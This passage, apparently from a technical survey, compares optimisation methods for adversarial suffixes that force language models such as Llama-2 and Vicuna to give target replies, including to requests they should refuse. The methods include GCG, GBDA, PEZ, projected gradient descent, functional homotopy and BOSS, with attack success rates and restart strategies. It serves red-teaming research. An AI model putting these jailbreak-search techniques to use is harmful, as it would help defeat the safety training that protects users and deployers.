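The last two methods work on real tokens with the full correction, and they did best on both success and fluency. This supports correct sampling, but the correction may not explain the result, because the methods also differ in their proposals. Uncorrected Langevin and Structured Voronoi Sampling are more closely matched, and their scores are almost the same. A method can also achieve a high success rate just by finding low-energy text, so Du and colleagues' comparison with GPT-2's own samples tests the distribution more directly. The average energy of text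 from p-NCG and GwL converged to that of 2,000 ordinary GPT-2 samples, while MuCoLa's levelled off at a different value.

Samplers without a guarantee can still be useful. With MuCoLa, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt was toxic fell from 52% to 8.8%. When the text had to contain given keywords, MuCoLa scored 99.7% on coverage, COLD 94.5%, and NeuroLogic, a beam search designed for the task, 91.0%. Human judges, however, rated NeuroLogic's text the most fluent of the three.

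### Mixing time

Knowing that a sampler has the correct long-run distribution doesn't tell us how many steps it needs to get close to it. The mixing time is the number of steps after which the chain's distribution is within a chosen distance of the target, whatever the starting point. The distance is usually total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes.

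The table of nine suffixes shows how large the gap can be. At T = 0.1, the target distribution gives AA a probability of about 3 in 10 million, but a Metropolis sampler that starts at AA has a 72% chance of staying there for 500 steps, in which case the run would give no sign that CC exists.

Qin and colleagues compared COLD with Mix-and-Match, which applies Metropolis–Hastings to real tokens. The task was to rewrite a story's ending to fit a changed beginning, while keeping the edits small. Mix-and-Match stayed much closer to the original ending (85 against 57 on a measure of overlap) but fitted the new beginning less well (about 66 against 73 on an automatic score). Qin and colleagues think it got stuck near the original ending. If so, COLD explored better in the time available, despite its weaker guarantee.

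A useful temperature for adversarial suffixes is probably low, as the example with 10⁹⁰ suffixes suggests, and low temperatures make barriers hard to cross. No published bound shows that any of these samplers mixes within a practical number of steps on a large language model. Even with the correction, a discrete Langevin step needs only two gradients and two loss evaluations, far less compute than evaluating GCG's 512 candidates, but it tests only one proposal.

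### What sampling offers that greedy search lacks

A sampler is meant to return many different solutions, whereas the lowest-loss suffixes from Nurlanov and colleagues' local search were often near-copies of one another. Random starting points may not be enough to prevent this. When Kumar and colleagues varied MuCoLa's starting text and its noise separately on 100 prompts, the starting text had little or no effect on diversity, nearly all of which came from the noise.

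Sampling also gives the frequency of each kind of suffix a defined meaning. If GCG finds one kind in 80% of its runs, that figure depends on the starting suffix, the length of the lists and the number of candidates as well as on the model. An 80% share among samples from π instead describes the model and the chosen temperature, and another researcher could check it with a different sampler. This holds only once the chain has mixed, because until then the share may just reflect where the chain began.

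## Does searching in a continuous space help?

The relaxation that COLD and MuCoLa use for sampling can also be used to search for a single suffix. Each gradient step then adjusts all 20 positions together, whereas GCG replaces one token at a time. But the search must eventually convert its result back to real tokens, which often raises the loss.

### The discretisation gap

Most relaxations replace the one-hot vector at each position with a mixture, a list of non-negative weights that add up to 1. The model's input at that position is then the weighted average of the token embeddings. A real suffix is the special case in which one token at each position has all the weight.

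Take an invented case with one position and embeddings of a single number s. Token A is at −1, token B at 1 and token C at 0.6, and the loss is

ℓ(s) = 0.5 + 3.5s².

Tokens A and B each have a loss of 4.0, and token C has a loss of 1.76. A half-and-half mixture of A and B lies at 0, where the loss is 0.5. The model would produce the target 61% of the time from the mixture, but only 2% of the time from A or B. The slope at the mixture is zero, so gradient descent stops there. Rounding to A or B then raises the loss by 3.5, which is the discretisation gap. C is the best real token, but rounding cannot select it because it has no weight in the mixture.

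The gap arises because the loss of an average differs from the average of the losses. A search that drew A or B at random and averaged their losses would correctly get 4.0. That average is always lowest when all the weight is on the best real token, so minimising it leaves no gap. But a program cannot take a gradient through a random choice between tokens.

In the worst case, the relaxed problem gives no information about the real one. Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Homotopy*, proved that finding the best input is NP-hard for networks of arbitrary design, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their proof builds a network that takes inputs of 0 or 1 and counts how many logical conditions hold. Each condition requires at least one of three statements to be true. If every input is one half, the three statements add up to 1.5, so the network counts every condition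 as met, even when the conditions contradict one another. The relaxed problem may be more informative for trained language models.

Wen and colleagues measured a related gap on GPT-2 Large. They optimised three extra tokens to help the model sort news articles into four topics, given four examples of each topic. Over 100 runs, free vectors reached an average accuracy of 79.9% and real tokens 74.2%, compared with 58.3% for the bare template. They optimised the two kinds of prompt separately, so the difference of almost six points includes both the accuracy lost by restricting the prompt to real tokens and any failure to find the best tokens.

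### Gumbel noise and GBDA

GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), which Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, optimises a distribution over texts. It keeps an adjustable score θ(i, v) for every token v at every position i, and at each step it draws random mixtures with weights

w(i, v) ∝ exp((θ(i, v) + g(i, v)) / T).

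Here g is Gumbel noise, g = −ln(−ln u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The program measures the loss on the mixtures and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. To return to text, it draws real tokens from the softmax of the scores and tests the results until one works.

When Gumbel noise is added to the scores, the token with the highest noisy score is an exact random draw from the softmax probabilities. If there are only two tokens and one scores 2 below the other, the lower-scoring token is still drawn 12% of the time, whatever the temperature T. Lowering T concentrates each mixture more heavily on one token but doesn't change which token that is, so exploration declines only as the gaps between scores grow.

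The table shows the effect in the invented case when A and B have equal scores and C's score is far lower.

| Temperature | Draws with over 99% of the weight on one token | Average loss of the mixtures | Average loss of real tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | almost none | 0.61 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 2% | 1.67 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 3.65 | 4.00 |
| 0.01 | 98% | 3.97 | 4.00 |

If the temperature falls too late, the search uses up its available compute improving mixtures. At T = 5 it measures a loss of 0.61, so it is unlikely to try C.

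Cooling too early causes a different problem. With two tokens, a token's weight w changes with its score at a rate of w(1 − w)/T. At T = 0.01, this rate is 25 for an even split, but only about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ when the noisy scores differ by 0.5. Most draws then give almost no gradient, and a few give a huge one. One large step can push a token's score far ahead before the search has compared the alternatives. Once its score is 10 higher than the other token's, the other token gets the higher noisy score in only about one in 22,000 draws.

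Even well-timed cooling may not make the search settle on one token. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that a low temperature makes individual draws resemble real tokens but doesn't make the underlying distribution favour one of them. If A and B had equal scores, the draws would keep switching between them.

Guo and colleagues tested GBDA on text classifiers in 2021, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. Each search started from a real text, with the score of each original token set 12 or 15 above the others. With GPT-2's vocabulary, this gives the original token a probability of 76% or 98%. Penalties discouraged changes in meaning and loss of fluency. After 100 steps, the program sampled up to 100 texts from the resulting probabilities and stopped at the first one that the classifier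 misclassified. BERT's accuracy at classifying news topics fell from 95.1% to 2.5%.

Any wrong label counted as a success, and the repeated draws gave the search many chances to overcome the gap. Forcing a chatbot to give a particular reply is harder, and GBDA almost always failed at it in Zou and colleagues' 2023 tests.

### PEZ: gradients from real tokens

Wen and colleagues' method, PEZ, keeps a free vector P for each position but never runs the model on it. Each step does the following:

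1. Find P′, the real token embedding nearest to P.
2. Run the model on P′ and compute the gradient g there.
3. Update the free vector: P ← P − γg, where γ is the step size.

At the end, PEZ returns the tokens nearest to the free vectors. The idea comes from training networks whose weights can take only a few values, where a continuous copy of each weight accumulates changes too small to alter the weight on their own.

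The earlier example with "red", "green" and "blue" at s = 0, 0.5 and 1 on the curve 3 − 4s + 5s² shows how searching in a continuous space can help. With γ = 0.02, the first step from "red", where the slope is −4, reaches only 0.08, so rounding after every step would always return to "red". PEZ lets the steps add up and reaches 0.32 after four of them, where the nearest token is "green", the best of the three. The slope at "green" is 1, so P then moves back by 0.02 per step until "red" is nearest again. From there PEZ repeats a cycle of four steps at "green" and one at "red", so its answer depends on when it stops.

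Recording the best prompt avoids this problem. Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues did this in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) when they ran PEZ for 3,000 steps to find prompts that would recreate given images. The optimisers they compared lowered their loss effectively, but an ordinary image captioner often wrote prompts that produced closer matches. The shortfall came from the loss, which scored how well text and image matched, rather than from the search.

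PEZ avoids low-loss mixtures of tokens because it measures the loss only on real tokens. But it applies each gradient at a different point from the one where it was computed, and it doesn't compare alternative tokens before changing one. With a single fixed task, the starting tokens are the only source of randomness.

Maus and colleagues used a similar conversion in their gradient-free search. Their optimiser proposed points in a space of 3,072 dimensions (four tokens with 768 numbers each), rounded each point to real tokens and measured the loss. Researchers still use PEZ as a baseline, for instance in *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026), a paper on image classification.

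### Descent on the probability simplex

The set of all possible mixtures at one position is called the probability simplex. An ordinary gradient step can leave it, because weights may become negative or stop adding up to 1. Projected gradient descent corrects this after every step. Geisler and colleagues' version first computes

w ← w − αG,

where G is the one-hot gradient at the current mixture and α is the step size. It then moves to the nearest valid mixture by subtracting the same number from every weight and setting negative results to zero.

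Suppose "red", "green" and "blue" have weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their slopes are 0, −1 and 2, and α is 0.2. The gradient step gives 0.6, 0.5 and −0.3. Subtracting 0.05 from each and setting the negative result to zero gives 0.55, 0.45 and 0, so "blue" drops out of the mixture. Over many steps, this gradually reduces the number of tokens in the mixture. In one run on the open model Falcon-7B-Instruct, the number with nonzero weight fell from about 65,000 to about 10 per position. That would still leave 10²⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens.

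A second projection limits how evenly the weights can be spread, as measured by the Gini index,

1 − (w₁² + w₂² + …),

which is 0 for a single token and 0.5 for an even split between two. To bring the index of the mixture above down to 0.32, the weights would have to become 0.8 and 0.2. Geisler and colleagues strengthen this limit gradually. After every step they also pick the highest-weighted token at each position, measure the loss of the resulting real suffix and save the best one found.

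Their 2024 test on Vicuna-7B gave each request one minute of computing time. Projected gradient descent succeeded on 87% of 100 requests, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. The four-point gap between projected gradient descent and GCG is well within chance. At the reported speeds, one minute allowed about 1,700 steps of projected gradient descent but only 18 of GCG. After a search over many settings, GBDA did far better here than in the 2023 comparison, which suggests that relaxations depend heavily on tuning.

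The test gives little evidence that the Gini projection itself helps. Adding it lowered the average loss from 0.085 to 0.078, with standard errors of 0.010 and 0.009. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over GBDA to the choice of relaxation. They also found that the search could go many steps without finding a better suffix made of real tokens.

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) links the strength of this projection to the difference between the relaxed loss and the loss after rounding, so the strength can change with that difference during the search instead of following a fixed schedule.

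#### Exponentiated gradient descent

Another way to stay on the simplex is to multiply the weights instead of subtracting from them. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, use the update

w ← w × exp(−ηG) / Z,

where η is the step size and Z makes the weights at each position add up to 1. With η = 0.2, the mixture in the example becomes about 0.58, 0.35 and 0.06. "Blue" therefore keeps some weight and could recover later. A token whose weight is exactly zero can never return under this rule. Like Geisler and colleagues, they choose the highest-weighted tokens after every step and save the best real suffix.

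Biswas and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently small step size, the basic update converges to a critical point, where the slopes give no downhill direction. The theorem requires a smooth loss, so, as they acknowledge, it does not cover models that use the common ReLU function, which has a sharp corner. It also does not cover the version in their experiments, which adds the Adam optimiser.

Even where the theorem applies, it covers only the relaxed loss. The half-and-half mixture of A and B is a critical point, so a search could converge to it, as the theorem allows, and still have a loss of 4 after rounding. On five open models, Biswas and colleagues report higher success rates for their method than for GCG or their own reimplementation of projected gradient descent, but recent papers rank these relaxations differently.

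#### Dense-to-sparse optimisation

Adaptive dense-to-sparse constrained optimisation (ADC), a 2024 method from Hu, Yu and colleagues, starts with many tokens in each mixture and gradually reduces the number allowed, at a pace that depends on the search's progress. One simple way to impose the limit is to keep the largest weights, set the others to zero and rescale. With a limit of two, the weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 would become 0.625, 0.375, 0 and 0. Once the limit reaches one, each position holds a real token, so no further rounding is needed.

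The speed at which the limit falls matters for the same reason as with Gumbel noise. If it falls too quickly, the search can drop a useful token before the rest of the suffix has changed enough to suit that token. If it falls too slowly, the search spends most of its steps on mixtures that no real suffix can match.

### Optimising a distribution and a suffix together

GBDA optimises a whole distribution, although the researcher usually needs only one good suffix. Wang, Wang and Shang (2025), in *Direct Prompt Optimization with Continuous Representations*, combine the two aims in a method called SGCG (Soft Greedy Coordinate Gradient). It stores the scores and a particular draw of Gumbel noise, which together determine a real token at each position:

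xᵢ = the token v with the highest θ(i, v) + g(i, v).

At each step, SGCG picks a random position, adjusts its scores by gradient descent and draws new noise for it. It then measures the loss with the token selected by the new scores and noise, and keeps all three if the loss is low enough. Choosing the highest score has no useful gradient, so the backward pass ignores the choice, a shortcut called a straight-through estimator. The scores carry information from earlier gradients, which GCG discards after every step.

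SGCG accepts a candidate only if it has the lowest loss among the last n candidates tested, where n is the length of the prompt. Wang, Wang and Shang describe this as accepting only decreases in loss. But the rule compares the candidate with other recent candidates rather than with the current prompt, so an accepted candidate can have a higher loss than the prompt it replaces. SGCG can therefore leave a local optimum, as GCG can.

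The method was tested on random target tokens and on fluent but irrelevant sentences. The table gives the average loss over five runs. The third column is for a method that rounds free vectors to real tokens after every step.

| Target | Model | Rounding every step | GCG | SGCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random token | Vicuna | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| One random token | Llama-2 | 4.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
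| Three random tokens | Vicuna | 6.82 | 3.11 | 2.66 |
| Three random tokens | Llama-2 | 6.34 | 3.33 | 2.86 |
| Fluent sentence | Vicuna | 1.91 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Fluent sentence | Llama-2 | 2.16 | 1.13 | 0.75 |

SGCG matched or beat GCG in nearly every row, but the paper does not report the spread between runs, so it is hard to say how reliable the smaller differences are.

Another test removed the acceptance check for the scores. On the small model OPT-350M, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 75.3% on one set of film reviews and from 84.0% to 68.1% on Amazon reviews. It fell by three points on a third set and rose by about the same amount on a fourth, a rise that Wang, Wang and Shang attribute to less overfitting. With the check, SGCG and GCG were within two points of each other on all four sets. Testing real tokens thus seems to have mattered more here than the continuous scores.

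### Changing the model instead of the tokens

A model's parameters are continuous even though its input is not. Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues use this in functional homotopy, which keeps the suffix as real tokens and smooths the problem by changing the model. A homotopy method solves an easy version of a problem and then gradually turns it into the hard one. Here the procedure is as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model so that it produces the target more readily, saving the intermediate versions.
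2. Search for a suffix that works on the most heavily altered version.
3. Use that suffix as the starting point for a less altered version, and continue until the search reaches the original model.

The table of nine suffixes shows how this could help. If fine-tuning changes the losses of AA, AC and CC to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, a search that accepts only improvements no longer gets stuck at AA and can go through AC to CC. When the search switches back to the original model, it is already at that model's best suffix.

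Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues tested the method on 200 requests that the models should refuse. The table gives success rates after 1,000 steps.

| Search | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random proposals | 37.5% | 47.0% |
| GCG | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Homotopy with random proposals | 99.5% | 76.5% |
| Homotopy with GCG | 99.0% | 77.5% |

A second table in the paper gives 69.5% for GCG on Llama-2. The improvements are large, but the step counts are biased in homotopy's favour. To save time, the method jumps between saved versions of the model, and when a search fails on one of them, the paper leaves the steps spent on that search out of the total. The fine-tuning adds little compute, since it took about 20 minutes for all 200 requests.

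The first two rows also provide evidence on whether the gradient helps. A GCG step took 85% longer than a random one, so 500 GCG steps took about as long as 925 random steps. On Llama-2, GCG succeeded on 53.5% of requests after 500 steps, well above the random search's 37.5% after 1,000. On Llama-3, with the same step counts, GCG succeeded on 44.5% and the random search on 47.0%. The Llama-2 result conflicts with Nurlanov and colleagues' finding of little difference. One possible reason is that this random search tries replacements at one position per step, while GCG spreads its candidates over the whole suffix. Within homotopy, the source of the proposals made almost no difference.

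Homotopy relies on neighbouring versions of the model having similar good suffixes. Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues found that suffixes that succeeded on the original Llama models often failed on fine-tuned versions, even though those versions were easier to attack. A suffix can therefore stop working as the model changes, and the search then has to repair it.

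## Is one long run better than many short ones?

When a search stops improving, a researcher can continue it, restart from scratch, or return to a suffix that the search passed over. Evaluations used for one option are not available for the others. *Claudini*, which uses AI agents to design new search methods, gives every method the same compute budget and suffix length. By the same rule, one run of 500 steps should be compared with ten runs of 50.

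### When ten short runs win

Suppose a run succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose one run of 500 steps succeeds half the time. If a run of 50 steps succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten such runs succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so the short runs are better. If a run of 50 steps succeeds only 2% of the time, that chance falls to 18%, and the long run is better. The two plans are equally good when a short run succeeds 6.7% of the time.

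When the budget doesn't divide evenly, the last run is shorter than the others. Let F(t) be the probability that a run succeeds within t steps. *Completion Probabilities and Parallel Restart Strategies under an Imposed Deadline* gives the chance of success for k full runs of t steps and a last run of t₀ steps as

1 − (1 − F(t))ᵏ(1 − F(t₀)).

Runs can't be arbitrarily short. GCG replaces at most one token per step, so it needs at least 20 steps to replace every token of a 20-token suffix.

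Often there is no clear point of success, and the researcher just wants the lowest loss. If the final losses of short runs follow a bell curve, the best of ten is about 1.5 standard deviations below their average. Ten short runs are then better than one long run if the long run's extra 450 steps would lower the average loss by less than that. Each added restart helps less than the one before, and the best of 100 is only 2.5 standard deviations below the average.

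The restart formula also assumes that every run has the same p, but a success rate averaged over many requests combines requests with different p. If half the requests always succeed and the other half never do, the average is 50% and restarts gain nothing. Hofer and colleagues found a milder version of this in their test on AI agents. A single GCG run succeeded about 25% of the time, so the formula predicts that at least one of four runs would succeed on 68% of tasks, but the actual figure was 50%.

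The same caution applies to Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues' results on Llama-2, where GCG succeeded on 53.5% of requests after 500 steps and 63.5% after 1,000. Two separate 500-step runs could have succeeded on at most 78% of requests, and might have done worse than the single 1,000-step run.

### Which run times favour restarts?

A restart throws away progress. It pays only if a run that has gone a long time without success has worse prospects than a new one. If every run restarts after t steps, the average total number of steps until success is

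t × (1 − F(t))/F(t) + the average length of the runs that succeed within t steps.

The first term counts the steps spent on failed runs. *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (Lorenz, 2017) uses this formula to work out which run-time distributions make restarts worthwhile. The table applies it to three invented cases.

| Run times | Average without restarts | Restart after | Average with restarts |
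|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000 steps | 500 | 500 steps | 750 |
| Same small chance of success at every step | 500 | any number of steps | 500 |
| 100 steps in 60% of runs, 5,000 in the rest | 2,060 | 100 steps | 167 |

In the first case, a run that has lasted 500 steps is on average only 250 steps from success, so abandoning it is a mistake. In the second, an old run is no better or worse than a new one. In the third, a run that has passed step 100 is certain to be one of the slow ones.

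Lorenz also gives a quick test: restarts help if the median run time is less than half the mean. *The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting* (2021) shows that they also help if the standard deviation of the run times is larger than the mean. Restarts can still help when either condition isn't met.

Restarting often helps when run times have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that very long runs are fairly common. The training times of small neural networks can follow this pattern. In *Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2007), restarting at the best moment cut the expected training time by 40%.

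Restarting helps little when run times have milder tails. Lorenz proves that some restart time always helps if run times are log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. But the gain is marginal unless the spread is large, with the slowest sixth of runs taking more than about 2.2 times the median. A badly chosen restart time can be worse than never restarting.

A search that accepts only improvements is an extreme case. In the table of nine suffixes, it gets stuck at AA from three of the nine starts, so its average time to reach CC is infinite. With restarts, it needs an average of 1.5 starts to reach CC.

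To choose a restart time, a researcher can do one set of long runs, record the step at which each succeeded and compute F(t) for every t. Someone without such data can use Luby's schedule, which mixes many short runs with a few longer ones (run lengths of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, each multiplied by a fixed number of steps). Its expected running time is at most a logarithmic factor longer than that of the best fixed restart time.

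### The starting prompt and the random path

A restart can change the starting suffix, the random draws or both. *ADAPT* separates the two effects in searches for text that activates a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B. Activations are scaled so that 1 is the strongest found in a large collection of ordinary text, and higher is better.

The experiment used two starting prompts from an earlier benchmark. The one with the highest average final activation was fluent text written by a language model, and the one with the lowest was a string of random tokens. GCG ran three times from each prompt on each of 50 features, most of them hard to activate. The median range of final activations across runs from the same prompt was 0.20. The fluent prompt beat the random one in 62% of comparisons.

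The random path therefore matters a lot even when the start is fixed. A range of 0.20 across three runs corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.12, so the best of six runs from one prompt should beat the average by about 0.15. The evidence on starting prompts is weaker. *ADAPT* calls the fluent prompt's advantage consistent, but 62% is close to an even split, and with only one prompt of each kind, the result may reflect those two prompts more than fluency.

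### Ten short runs, then four longer ones

If runs from the same start diverge this much, it makes sense to begin several and continue only the promising ones. *Breadth Beats Depth* does this for a single suffix meant to work on many requests. Its method, BOSS, has three stages:

1. Run a GCG-style search ten times for 30 steps, always from the same suffix but with different random draws.
2. Pick four of the ten resulting suffixes and continue each for 50 steps.
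3. Choose the final suffix from all 14, the ten from the first stage and the four from the second.

The total is 10 × 30 + 4 × 50 = 500 steps, the same as the single long run. Both test 128 candidates per step.

BOSS also ranks suffixes differently. The usual ranking uses the average loss over the 20 training requests, but a suffix can improve that average by lowering the loss on requests that are already easy. BOSS first excludes suffixes that bring clearly fewer requests below a loss threshold than the best one does. It ranks the rest by a weighted sum of the average loss and the loss on the hardest half of the requests.

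The table gives success rates on 200 test requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaged over three random seeds. I-GCG changes several tokens at once, and GJO relaxes the target the model must produce. The two middle columns use the new ranking for one of the two choices and the average loss for the other.

| Base method | One long run | BOSS, new ranking for stage 2 only | BOSS, new ranking for stage 3 only | Full BOSS |
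|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.7% | 55.0% | 65.2% | 78.7% |
| I-GCG | 29.8% | 51.8% | 57.0% | 66.8% |
| GJO | 64.3% | 76.8% | 62.8% | 82.7% |

The full method's gains are far larger than the spread between seeds, which was at most 3.5 points in the first and last columns. When the same suffixes were tried on seven other models, GCG's average success rate rose from 52.5% to 69.7%.

It is harder to say how much of this comes from breadth. No column shows short runs with the ordinary average loss for both choices, so the table mixes the effect of several runs with that of a better ranking. A second experiment kept the budget at 500 steps and varied the number of initial runs. Several runs generally did better than one, and results often peaked at around ten, so adding more runs did not always help. This experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects either, because each extra run also gives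 the ranking another suffix to choose from.

A cleaner control would save 14 suffixes along one long run and rank them the same way. Most of the success of Nurlanov and colleagues' random search came from choosing well among suffixes it had already tested, so this control might do much better than the plain long run.

The paper also reports that BOSS cut GCG's running time from 471 minutes to 195. It attributes the saving to the staged structure, but 500 steps need the same number of loss evaluations in any arrangement. Running the short searches in parallel could reduce the wait, but the paper doesn't describe doing this. With suffixes optimised on another model, Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, GCG's success rate rose from 70.5% to 81.0%. The caption for these results describes all the standard deviations as "placeholders", so only the averages are usable.

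### Buffers, beams and populations

BOSS keeps several suffixes only at the end of each stage. Other searches keep them at every step.

A buffer is a list of the best suffixes tested so far. At each step, the search removes the best one from the list, tests changes to it and adds the results. In *FLRT*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) adopted a buffer to stop the loss from occasionally rising, as it does in plain GCG, and found that this worked.

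In the table of nine suffixes, a buffer also gets the search out of AA. After testing the four swaps from AA, the search takes the next-best suffix on its list, AC, and finds CC from there. But on a real model, one step can add hundreds of suffixes that differ from the same incumbent by a single token. The buffer may then fill with near-copies, and the search has to work through many of them before it gets far from the trap.

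Beam search, which HotFlip used to combine several changes, can also build up a prompt. BEAST, which *ADAPT* used for comparison, adds one token at a time to the end, choosing from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps the extended prompts with the lowest loss. It needs no gradient, but it can't change an early token that later turns out to be a bad choice.

EPO (Evolutionary Prompt Optimization) improves a set of complete prompts, called a population, side by side and keeps prompts that balance activation and fluency differently. In *ADAPT*'s benchmark of 486 features, the best of six independent GCG runs beat EPO on 63% of features. *ADAPT* attributes this to EPO's selection across the whole population, which soon fills it with minor variations of one prompt. The comparison is uneven because EPO also optimizes for fluency, while the benchmark scores only activation.

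*ADAPT*'s own method starts with separate beam searches and keeps their descendants in three groups. Prompts from all three groups compete for most places in the population, but each group always keeps its two best prompts, and no group can take more than twice its share of the remaining places. A strong group can therefore grow without eliminating the others. This method beat GCG on 70% of features and BEAST on 84%. However, it also uses a better start and a second way of proposing tokens, so the result doesn't show how much the groups contribute.

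### Settle, perturb, settle again

Independent restarts become less effective as the problem grows. Lourenço, Martin and Stützle explain in *Iterated Local Search* that on large problems, nearly all the local optima found from random starts have about the same objective value. Much better optima exist, but the chance of reaching one from a random start shrinks as the problem grows.

Iterated local search keeps most of what it has found:

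1. Improve the current solution until it settles at a local optimum.
2. Change a few parts of it at random.
3. Let it settle again, and decide whether to keep the new local optimum or go back to the old one.

In an invented example, a 20-token suffix is made of ten separate pairs, each with the losses in the table of nine suffixes, and the total loss is the sum over the pairs. From a random start, each pair gets stuck at AA with probability one third. A full restart succeeds only if all ten pairs avoid getting stuck, which happens 1.7% of the time.

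Now suppose the search instead changes one random token after settling. If that token belongs to a stuck pair, the pair escapes half the time and otherwise returns to AA. A pair already at CC always returns there. The table gives the average number of attempts needed to bring every pair to CC.

| Method | 20 positions | 40 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Full random starts | 58 | about 3,300 |
| One-token changes after the first start | 37 | 100 |

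Each attempt is also shorter. At 20 positions, a suffix with one changed token settles after one swap, compared with about nine for a new random suffix. The example makes the method look better than it is, because its pairs don't affect one another, so repairing one never damages the rest.

Lourenço and colleagues saw both advantages when searching for short routes between cities. With 5,915 cities and two minutes on a PC of the time, random restarts completed 34 local searches and produced routes that were on average 6.9% longer than the best known. Iterated local search completed 8,820 local searches, and its routes were on average 0.66% longer than the best known.

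The size of the change has to suit the problem. If it is too small, the search keeps returning to the same local optimum, and if it is too large, the method becomes random restarts. In a problem of assigning 30 items to locations, exchanging three items at a time and keeping only improvements gave an average score of 2.51 (lower is better), worse than the 0.77 from random restarts. Making the same small exchanges but accepting every new local optimum, even a worse one, lowered the score to 0.0. A temperature can also control whether the search accepts a new local optimum, as in simulated annealing.

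### How large a jump?

A search can also test larger changes directly, without first settling on an intermediate suffix. A 20-token suffix has about 190 billion neighbours that differ in two tokens, against 640,000 that differ in one. Some suffixes that no single swap can improve have better double-swap neighbours, but these are hard to find. If 1,000 of the 190 billion double swaps lower the loss, a search that tries 512 random ones per step would find an improvement about once in 370,000 steps.

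Gradient-based lists can reduce the number of possible double swaps to about 12 million, with 256 tokens listed per position. If all 1,000 useful ones were among them, a step would find one about 4% of the time. But the first-order estimate scores each token as if the rest of the suffix stayed the same. For a pair like "guten Morgen", where neither word helps without the other, both words may score poorly and be left off the lists. Iterated local search is less demanding, since its random change only has to produce a suffix from which ordinary swaps can reach a better one.

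Large jumps also overwrite useful tokens. Suppose some of the 20 tokens are already correct and the search replaces a few at random. The table gives the chance that all the correct tokens remain.

| Tokens replaced | 5 of 20 already right | 15 of 20 already right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 55% | 5% |
| 5 | 19% | 0.006% |

Early in a search, there is little progress to lose, so replacing many tokens at once is a reasonable way to explore. Later, it almost always makes the prompt worse. This suggests replacing many tokens at first and fewer as the search goes on.

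*Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (Shahgir, Kong and colleagues, 2023) tested such a schedule on the image generator Stable Diffusion. The search was for five-token suffixes that swap one object for another, such as a cabin for a backpack in a forest. At first, every candidate replaced all five tokens. The chance of replacing each token then fell steadily to 25% by step 75 of 100 and stayed there. By that point about a quarter of candidates were exact copies of the incumbent, so the loss could hardly ever rise.

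The schedule succeeded in 26.4% of 1,000 attempts, compared with 24.4% for a search that changed one token at a time. This two-point difference is about what chance would produce.

The comparison also put the single-token search at a disadvantage. Both searches considered only five replacements for each of the five tokens. This allows 25 different single swaps, so nearly all of the single-token search's 512 candidates per step were repeats. Replacing all five tokens at once allows 3,125 combinations, and 512 draws cover about 470 of them. The schedule therefore tested far more distinct suffixes with the same number of evaluations, but still gained little.

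Shahgir and colleagues attribute their result to CLIP, Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which treats a prompt more like a bag of separate words than a sentence. If they are right, simultaneous changes to a prompt interfere with one another less than they would in a chatbot, where changing a lot at once may be riskier.

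## When has a search converged?

Whether to continue a search, restart it or accept its answer depends on whether it has converged. That word can mean four different things:

- The loss has stopped changing.
- No single swap lowers the loss, so the suffix is a single-swap local optimum.
- The search has found the global minimum, the suffix with the lowest loss of all.
- Repeated runs end with the same result.

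In the table of nine suffixes, a search that always takes the best improving swap ends at AA from three different starts. Its loss stays at 2.0 because no single swap lowers it, even though CC has a loss of 0.5. GCG with all four swaps finds CC, but its loss never stops changing because the search then alternates between AC and CC.

### Why a search that only improves must stop

Suppose a search replaces the incumbent only with a suffix that has a strictly lower loss. The loss falls with every swap, so no suffix can become the incumbent twice. There are |V|ⁿ suffixes of n tokens, where |V| is the vocabulary size, so the incumbent can change at most |V|ⁿ − 1 times and must eventually stop changing.

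A limit of about 10⁹⁰ swaps is too large to be useful as an estimate of running time. Requiring each swap to lower the loss by a minimum amount gives a much lower limit, because the token-forcing loss cannot fall below zero. For example, a search that starts at a loss of 10.8 and accepts only swaps that lower it by at least 0.01 can accept at most 1,080 swaps.

The proof doesn't show that the final suffix is a single-swap local optimum, since the search may never test a swap that would improve it. To ensure that it is one, the search must test every possible swap from that suffix. It can test them in order or draw them at random, provided that every swap has at least a fixed probability δ > 0 of being tested at each step. The probability that a useful swap goes untested for t steps is then at most (1 − δ)ᵗ, which tends to zero.

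GCG's lists don't meet this condition. With one prompt and one target, the lists change only when the incumbent suffix changes. They contain 5,120 of the 640,000 possible swaps, and the rest can't be tested until then. A version of GCG that accepted only improvements could therefore get stuck permanently at a suffix that a single unlisted swap would improve.

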